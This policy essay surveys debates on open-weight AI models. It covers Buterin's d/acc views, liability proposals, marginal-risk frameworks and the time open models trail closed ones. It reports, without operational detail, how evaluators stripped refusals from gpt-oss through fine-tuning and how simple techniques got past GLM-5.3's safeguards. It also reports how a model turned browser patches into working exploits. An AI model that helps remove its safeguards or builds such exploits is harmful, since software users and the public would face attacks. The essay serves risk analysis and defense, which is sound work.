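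States might never agree to build the system. Kokotajlo wants international control of AI and thinks it could work even if attack is generally easier than defense. Noah Weinberger, a political science student who commented on Kokotajlo's repost, doubted that any international treaty on advanced AI could be enforced while China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto in the UN Security Council. Buterin's design avoids part of this problem because the chips stop unless all three bodies sign, so a deadlock causes a pause instead of preventing one. But any one of the three could then shut down most of the world's AI, and governments would fight hard over who holds that power.

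### Making people pay for damage

Buterin also wants the law to reward care before an emergency arises. The usual alternative is a rule that applies to particular models. His example was SB-1047, a bill proposed in California. It would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune, and made them liable if they took too little care. Opponents called the bill a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because even Meta's open-weight Llama 3 was probably below the threshold. He thought the bill's larger fault was that training cost was a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

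Liability rules stay useful for longer, since they apply to damage however someone causes it. Buterin would place liability mainly on users, because they decide exactly what the AI does. Users who might have to pay would want AI that checks with them often, and would be wary of independent agents that could run out of control. He also worried that developers held liable for everything might close their models, demand identity documents and refuse to serve whole regions of the world.

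He admitted that some users are anonymous and others have too little money to pay for a catastrophe, but replied that the average customer is worth suing, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. This argument works for a company whose careless AI agent damages a supplier's records, but not for a terrorist, who already risks prison or death and has no reason to worry about a lawsuit.

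The next candidates are deployers, the companies that run a model as a service. Buterin accepted that open models are a problem here, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a deployer. He thought this manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, he thought, the rule would do little good but also little harm. That answer suits the danger from superintelligence, where the strongest model matters most. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make a dangerous virus, and an open model that can do this is no safer because a better closed one exists.

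Developers raise the same difficulty, because fine-tuning can remove their safeguards. Buterin suggested a general principle, a "tax" on control. People who keep control of what they build would have to use perhaps 20 percent of that control for purposes that the law sets, and people who build things they do not control would be exempt. Taken literally, this would give a developer who fears lawsuits a reason to publish the weights and escape the obligation. Someone worried about terrorists would want developers to have a reason not to publish them.

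Buterin's most original suggestion deals better with an anonymous attacker. He would make the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over their machines, for instance by hacking, and uses them to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company leaves a DNA synthesiser connected to the internet with a weak password, and an attacker's AI uses it to make part of a virus. The company could be held liable even if the attacker were never found, so it would have a strong reason to secure the synthesiser beforehand, whether the attacker's model was open or closed. Buterin liked this idea because it would push owners everywhere to improve their defenses, and so pay for some of the protection d/acc calls for.

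Liability has limits too. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, and a company that is already certain to go bankrupt has no further reason to be careful. A small hospital might have to pay for a crime committed against it. Making owners liable for hijacked equipment also doesn't cover a terrorist who buys the equipment legally. Buterin himself warned against too much enthusiasm for liability, because ordinary people need the freedom to experiment without fear of being sued.

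### Why Buterin ranks armies above terrorists

Liability cannot reach what Buterin calls "above-the-law" actors, which he considers the most dangerous. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster. He pointed to fifty years of biosecurity, in which militaries have been willing to do frightening things and have easily made mistakes, and to the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules.

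Vitalik Buterin used Covid-19 to argue that central authorities can themselves be a source of danger. He wrote that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, a claim that remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued more generally that people might accept a world dictatorship run by their own government, but few would accept one run by a major government chosen at random.

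Buterin had tested how strong this distrust was with nine polls on Twitter. In each, voters chose between one group having sole access to advanced AI for ten years and everyone waiting ten years longer for it. Most voters preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen, who sympathised, pointed out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder on Twitter tend to be interested in alternatives to state control.

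Even if Buterin's ranking is right, it does not settle the question about terrorists, because he was asking who might build or misuse a superintelligent AI, which no terrorist group is likely to do. Someone could agree that armies are the greater danger and still oppose publishing the weights of a model that helps people make viruses. Publishing the weights does not restrain an army either, since its engineers can download them too. A separate question is how many deaths from misuse would be acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of takeover.

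Buterin thinks that people who fear central power should still take attackers seriously. In *d/acc* he criticised people who use the label but describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and a larger group who are excited about "decentralized AI" but pay too little attention to defense. He expects the strongest to rule wherever attack is easy, perhaps after first offering protection, so a wave of terrorism could produce the kind of government that decentralisers most fear.

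d/acc therefore does not support the release of every model. If publishing a model helped attackers a lot and defenders very little, it would fail the test that Buterin applies to other technologies. He did not say in either of his 2025 essays how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep it closed.

### Buterin's position in 2026

Buterin's view of slowing down has changed little. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers, Buterin replied that it would be better to build his emergency brake and save it until the risks became acute. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* that Buterin also wanted to distinguish huge data centers from small or decentralized systems, so that limits on the data centers would not hold back the others.

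Buterin defended a similar position in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the hardware company Extropic, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. According to a Coinlive summary, Buterin said that human-level AI would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but questioned whether humanity could choose the slower path. a16z crypto's description of *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents d/acc as a way to avoid concentrated power and loss of control, and does not mention terrorists. The description of a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a rebroadcast of the debate, also highlights concentrated power.

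In May, Buterin discussed "sanctuary technology", his term for systems that keep people safe and help them cooperate without taking away their freedom. This idea fits protective defenses better than surveillance. The conversation, published as Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, also covered the danger of relying too much on automated systems.

Buterin made his clearest new statement about open models in October. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, had deliberately left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1, and iProUP reported that Buterin supported the decision. He wrote that restricting what people can use a model for is much less bad than restricting who can use it. He argued that the world needs as much time as possible to check old code and prove new code correct before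 the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He remains optimistic about the outcome, and said in September that he was betting about 90 percent of his wealth that AI will not destroy the security of cryptocurrencies.

This goes further than his 2025 essays, in which he relied mostly on safeguards outside the model. He now approves of a developer withholding a dangerous capability from everyone, including defenders. He still objects to identity checks for every use of AI, and has warned of a society in which people become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens according to their credentials and nationality. His position conflicts with plans to give vetted defenders stronger tools than the public gets.

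Buterin is still reluctant to leave the best models with a few trusted companies. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, published in December 2026, he criticised Plan C, a strategy in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought it could create mistrust even among the laboratories that care about safety. He called instead for more defensive capacity, wider access to open-weight AI, and splitting the weights of models, presumably so that no single party holds a complete copy. This would make it harder for one company or thief to misuse a model alone. Because splitting weights is the opposite of publishing them, it could apply only to models that their developers had decided not to release.

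## How is the added danger of an open model measured?

Deciding which models are too dangerous to publish requires estimating their marginal risk, meaning the danger they would add. Disputes about open weights are often about how large that risk is and what to compare the model with.

An open model may give accurate answers about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so may a search engine. Someone who looks only at the model's answers will call it dangerous, even though they might conclude that it adds no danger if they checked the internet first.

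### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make such disagreements easier to settle. The 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Borrowing from the way security engineers analyse threats, they proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

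- **Threat.** Say what the attack is, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state agency.
- **Existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm people already face without open models.
- **Existing defenses.** Work out what already protects people, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abusive images.
- **Evidence of added risk.** Look for harm that open models add and that the existing defenses will not stop. A spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it, so AI-written emails may add less risk than they seem to.
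- **Ease of defending.** Ask how defenders could adapt to the new risk, including by using AI themselves.
- **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the estimate takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite verdicts. One was the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had programs that search for flaws automatically, and defenders used the same programs to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had found flaws with open models. Keeping the models closed might not have helped much, because an operator cannot easily tell an engineer checking a program from a criminal looking for a way in. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using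 them.

The paper's other example was fake sexual images of real people, for which it found the marginal risk considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the fine-tuned version, anyone could use it without skill. Some of these models ran on a phone. The paper said it was generally too late to stop the models from spreading, but it supported action against the fine-tuned versions and the websites that distribute the images.

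In both cases nobody could recall the weights. The cases differed in what attackers could already do and how well others could respond, and a general argument about openness would have left out these differences.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six left at least one step incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies alone could not show that open models had increased the danger to society. The incomplete studies also do not show that there was no increase.

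### How the US government used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, prepared it after receiving 332 public comments. Many commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, urged officials to focus on marginal risk, and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopted the idea.

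NTIA officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for powerful models than for smaller models and other technology, such as search engines. Future open models also had to add to the risk from those already available, since no rule could undo earlier releases. The officials wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems that pose a similar balance of risks and benefits. They cautioned, however, that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

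They concluded that the evidence available in 2024 was not enough to decide whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. They advised the government to collect evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the danger grew. They also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release.

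Both documents come from an earlier stage of the debate. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The largest change in methods is that some developers now test, before releasing a model, what an attacker could modify it to do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI measured the added danger of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, by building the most dangerous version it could and testing that. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which a determined attacker would change.

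They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods to produce versions that no longer refused requests and were as capable in biology and hacking as they could make them. They did not publish these versions.

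The results were judged against an absolute standard and against other models. The standard was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

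In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models. But before the researchers altered it, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. The altered gpt-oss answered written questions very well, sometimes better than experts, but was much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

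The extra training helped little with hacking, and o3 matched or beat gpt-oss throughout. Neither model completed any of the simulated attacks on practice networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

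Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the available biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The margin of safety in biology was smaller than that conclusion suggests. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed the work before release, o3 was itself close to the High level. It had beaten the expert benchmark on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory procedures. The altered gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on this skill, so the judgement that it was below High relied heavily on one weakness.

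The researchers admitted that the comparisons were also rough. They had not altered the other open models in the same way, so the results understated what an attacker could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. The biology comparison with o3 was skewed the other way. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the model. A real attacker would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, so gpt-oss may have added more than the scores showed.

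Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks. A controlled trial in which people attempt laboratory work with and without an AI measures uplift more directly, but it takes much longer than a set of questions.

### The rising baseline

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of what is already available, so the next developer compares its model with a more dangerous world. This objection would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

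Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100, and each of five new open models adds 20 percent to the risk left by the one before. The first raises it to 120, the second to 144, and the next three to about 173, 207 and 249, which is about 2.5 times the starting risk. A developer that released any model adding less than 25 percent to the existing risk would have approved all five, while a fixed limit of 150 on the total risk would have stopped the third.

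This can happen even if every company acts in good faith. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Those companies could compare their next models with gpt-oss, and OpenAI could then compare its next open model with theirs. Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because a small increase may look like no increase, and several in a row could go unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues reported margins of error several points wide on some of their tests.

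The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small increases in risk can add up, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators first set the level of risk they will tolerate and then measure each increase against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge open models only against earlier open models. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it, which lowers the baseline again. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so the baseline among open models can only rise unless defenses improve. The NTIA officials' third condition has this fault because it compared future open models with those already released. Their caveat about equally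 unsafe systems shows that they saw the danger, but they set no limit to prevent it.

Wallace and colleagues raised the objection to their own method. They urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach the High level or beyond without any one release adding much risk. OpenAI's test partly guards against this, since the High level does not change when a competitor releases a model, but OpenAI set that level itself and can change it.

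### Who does the measuring?

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, objected that OpenAI had based its decision on a moving target and internal rules, without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is only partly fair. OpenAI invited outside assessors to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results, though not to repeat the expensive experiments. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent, and OpenAI ran further experiments in response to its reviewers. However, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and judged whether the altered model had reached High, and the outside assessors could give advice but not stop the release.

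Other developers published far less. Within weeks, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They concluded that one company can release, after minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The careless release then raises the baseline for all companies, including those that test thoroughly.

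Even careful developers may measure different things because, as Zhang (2026) found in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, they routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. A model could help a biology student a great deal and a professional virologist hardly at all, so two companies that assumed different attackers could test the same model and honestly report opposite results. Zhang proposed that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time in advance. Like the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial, this would make it harder to choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

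The attacker who alters an open model and the attacker who uses it may be different people. A well-funded group can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and a novice then only has to download it. The attacker OpenAI described, who has millions of dollars to spend on computing, is therefore relevant to its High level in biology, which concerns help for novices, even though no novice has that much money.

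Zhang also reported that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low estimate of marginal risk may therefore mean only that the testers did not find the method a real attacker would use.

### What if an equal model is already public?

Supporters of open release have a strong reply to much of this, which is that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already public. A terrorist will download the older model instead, while researchers and small companies lose whatever the new one would have offered them. OpenAI could point to rival open models that scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of its biology tests.

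The reply is sound when the equal model is already public. It is weaker when a developer only expects a competitor to publish one soon, because withholding its own model would still give defenders some time. How much time depends on how closely open models follow the frontier.

Two models with equal scores may also differ in practice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not capture how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, or how often it invents facts. If a new model scores no higher than the old one but runs on a laptop instead of a rack of expensive processors, many more people can use it in private.

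The argument that an equally dangerous model is already available cannot justify the first release at a given level of danger. It is most useful to the companies that follow, which can repeat it for every release. If one developer's restraint is useless because others will not show any, the natural conclusion is that restraint has to apply to all of them, perhaps through compulsory testing, not that the risk is acceptable.

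### Combining the two measures

Newer proposals therefore combine marginal risk with fixed limits and worst-case tests. The most detailed is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

Under their framework, a developer compares a new model with existing tools and models, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended. It must also attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did, and assess the most capable version it can produce. It then compares the result with limits set in advance. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of one.

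Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a closed model, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. The developer publishes the weights if the risk is low, releases the model in stages or only to approved users if the risk is moderate, and suspends the release if the risk crosses a red line.

Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, Z.AI's own model. Selected security partners tested it first, Z.AI then offered wider access through its servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also address the rising baseline by asking developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases should change the limit.

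The framework partly reintroduces the problem by basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models well below the frontier need only lighter checks, but a model far behind the frontier in 2028 could be more capable than any model that worried people in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A fixed limit therefore works only if developers also test models that seem unremarkable for their time.

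### How the measure fits d/acc

Marginal risk suits d/acc better than simply testing a model for dangerous knowledge, because it accounts for defenses. Kapoor and colleagues ask how easily people can defend against a new threat. Tse and colleagues go further and make a society's resilience part of the limit, so a model may be safe to release in one society but not in a less prepared one.

In the example of the five releases, each release multiplies the risk by 1.2. If defenders cut the risk by a sixth after each one, it returns to 100 every time. If they do this after only three of the five, the risk ends 44 percent higher than it started. The d/acc programme therefore needs defenders to keep pace for as long as developers keep publishing more capable models.

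The measure is less useful for deciding whether open release is a good policy, because it covers one model at a time. Kapoor and colleagues said their framework was incomplete for release decisions. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of publishing a model, or the losses from withholding it, against the added risk. It also cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of yet, such as Nielsen's "recipes for ruin".

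Kapoor and colleagues also left AI takeover out of their analysis, although preventing one AI from dominating is a main reason Buterin wants capable models to be widely available. A model might add some risk of terrorism while making it harder for a single company to control everyone's AI, and an estimate of marginal misuse risk would include only the terrorism risk. Another model might add no measurable risk and do nothing to spread power, because people already have similar ones. To compare a policy of open release with one of restriction, d/acc writers would need to estimate the combined risks and benefits of a series of models, and the defenses people could realistically build over the same years.

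## How long do defenders have before open models catch up?

When a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, criminals who want one without safeguards have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a similar model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this wait an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She argued that the wait always ends, so society should use it to build defenses. How much this helps depends on how long the wait lasts and how long the defenses take to build.

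### Why restriction can only delay

Toner began by noting that training the world's most capable model costs more every year, but that matching a given level of performance becomes much cheaper once someone has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 at an estimated computing cost of at least $4.6 million. Two years later, Mosaic claimed it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

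Toner therefore distinguished between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever systems are most capable at a given time. Governments that want to follow progress towards human-level AI can keep watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters as models improve. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. One or two companies may have models with that ability at first, but the number grows every year, and a rule against it would eventually have to cover people with gaming computers.

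Misuse by terrorists belongs with the fixed capabilities, because a model that can help make smallpox is just as dangerous after better models appear. Toner compared this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually suspect anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. For the same reason, she thought export controls on chips could limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

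She thought that trying to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely, as supporters of nonproliferation wanted, would be both ineffective and oppressive. She also criticised supporters of open source who point out that restriction will fail but propose nothing to deal with the danger that remains.

Toner's alternative is to make the buffer longer and use it well. Companies can delay its end by keeping new frontier models private for a while, as most already do. Researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI had reported that, in some of its tests, its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

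### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates from 2026 put open models two to seven months behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first did as well.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November 2026. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, when Kimi was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date. Several earlier open models were between two and six months behind when they came out.

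Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the lag with its own index, which combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers compared the best open model with earlier closed ones, and found an average lag of four months. They counted a statistical tie as catching up. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

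Such figures may understate the gap. Epoch's researchers noted that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, and a poorly hosted model may look weaker than it is.

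Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so a capability may exist for months before any public test detects it. Defenders such as hospitals can use those months to prepare only if the company tells them what its model can do.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. It gave each model 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also asked the models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed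 model released almost seven months before it. AISI considered the network test weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results compare the models' attacking ability but don't show whether any of them could breach a well-protected company.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that open models were catching up in hacking. Later evidence is less clear. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and put open ones about 5.7 months behind. The firm also found that the length of task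 the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

An average lag can be misleading when an attack depends on one particular skill. Testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

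In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated, complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. About four months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model with strong skills of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

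The lag could grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were three to six months behind in September 2026. It says the gap for Chinese models might reach nine months because the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia, and Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. This is a prediction, however, and Chinese companies have caught up quickly before. DeepSeek is already moving to Chinese chips.

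### Does a model have to run on a laptop?

People who want a model on their own computer have to wait longer. Toner wrote that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Buterin estimates that the step from supercomputer to laptop takes about five years. Both are rough rules of thumb. Buterin also experimented with local models, but he did not measure how many years behind the laptop was.

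Attackers can rent computers to run open models that are too large for a laptop. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network would cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For a few dollars, a criminal can therefore use a strong open model years before an equally good one can run on a home computer. Renting leaves payment records and gives the hosting company some chance to notice the crime, which running a model on a laptop would not.

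For most attacks, defenders' buffer ends when a developer publishes the weights. Being able to run a model on a laptop matters more to the user Buterin has in mind, who wants an AI that no company can observe or switch off.

### How long would people be exposed?

People are exposed from the day attackers get a capability until the day a defense against it is in place. A simple sum gives the length of that period:

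exposure = time the defense needs − open lag − advance warning

The open lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one. Advance warning is any time defenders had before the capability appeared in a closed model. If preparing a defense takes no longer than the open lag plus the advance warning, the defense is ready by the time an open model has the capability.

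Suppose the lag is four to seven months and nobody had any warning. A software repair that takes three months is ready one to four months before the open model arrives. A medical countermeasure that takes 24 months leaves people exposed for 17 to 20 months. If the developers of open models waited another 12 months before publishing, the exposure would fall to between five and eight months. (The three and 24 months are illustrations, and real defenses vary widely.)

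Twelve months of advance warning would reduce the exposure as much as a 12-month delay, without keeping a useful model from anyone. But a forecast can be wrong, and governments may hesitate to spend money based on one, whereas a delay works even if nobody predicted the danger.

Measuring the lag more accurately is most useful to people planning defenses that take several months, such as replacing old software across an industry. A defense that takes six months leaves four months of exposure if the lag is two months, and none if the lag is nine months. A defense that takes 24 months leaves 22 months of exposure if the lag is two months and 15 if the lag is nine months, which is dangerous either way.

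The time a defense needs includes the time it takes to reach people. Mozilla, for example, publishes repairs to Firefox's code some time before the browser's about 200 million users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 those repairs, and for about $1,000 of computing the model worked out what the flaws had been and built an attack. The attack could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page in a browser that had not yet been updated.

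The open lag was no help in this case because GLM-5.3 was already public. A lag protects people only until an open model gains the capability. After that, any newly discovered flaw the model can exploit is dangerous immediately, and people stay exposed for as long as it takes to repair the flaw and deliver the update. The best use of a buffer in cybersecurity may therefore be to speed up repairs in general, as well as to fix known flaws. Toner similarly called for companies to build new cyber capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers could get them, and to design that software to improve as AI does.

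Some defenses can also start before anyone knows what the threat is. A city could install air filters years before a dangerous model exists, and those years count as advance warning in the calculation. This is a good argument for the general protections Buterin favors, especially in fields where a specific remedy takes years.

### Where can defenses act?

A defense does not have to stop an attack completely to be useful. Bernardi and colleagues described how an AI capability leads to harm in five steps. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models work on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues used the word "adaptation" for measures that work on the other three, which remain possible after the weights are public:

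- **Avoidance** makes dangerous use harder or less attractive. If a company hides its employees' contact details, criminals have more trouble sending them convincing fraudulent emails.
- **Defense** makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot tell which to trust.

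As example measures against an attack on a power grid or water system, Bernardi and colleagues listed better detection of intruders, AI-assisted security, spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. They did not judge how well each would work.

Some of these measures take less time than others, which makes a long period of exposure easier to manage. A water company might need years to replace its old control systems but only a few months to write and rehearse a plan for running the pumps by hand. Until it replaces them, an attack might still succeed, but the taps would be dry for hours instead of weeks. Toner's own examples included plans for recovering from large cyberattacks and stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic, although she stressed that she was an expert in neither field.

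Bernardi and colleagues also argued that adaptation interferes less with beneficial uses than restriction does. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists working on cures. A society that can cope with the dangerous uses has less reason to give up the good ones. They did not propose abandoning restrictions, though. They compared restriction to cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate, both of which are necessary.

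### Will anyone use the time?

Everything so far assumes that defenders start work as soon as they see the danger. Yudkowsky doubts that people build defenses before the harm occurs. In the same comment under Kokotajlo's repost, he noted that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

If defenders start work on a countermeasure that takes 24 months only after someone has used an open model in an attack, people are exposed for at least 24 months. Delaying the model's release by a year would then postpone the attack by a year but would not shorten the exposure, because the defenders would also start a year later. Toner's strategy therefore needs someone with the money and authority to act on a warning before an attack happens.

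Bernardi and colleagues' historical examples partly support Yudkowsky. Pedestrian accidents in the United Kingdom rose before speed limits and safety campaigns helped bring them down. Society adapted, but only after many people had been hurt. A country can live through a period of road accidents, but a single engineered pandemic might do too much damage for people to learn from it in the same way.

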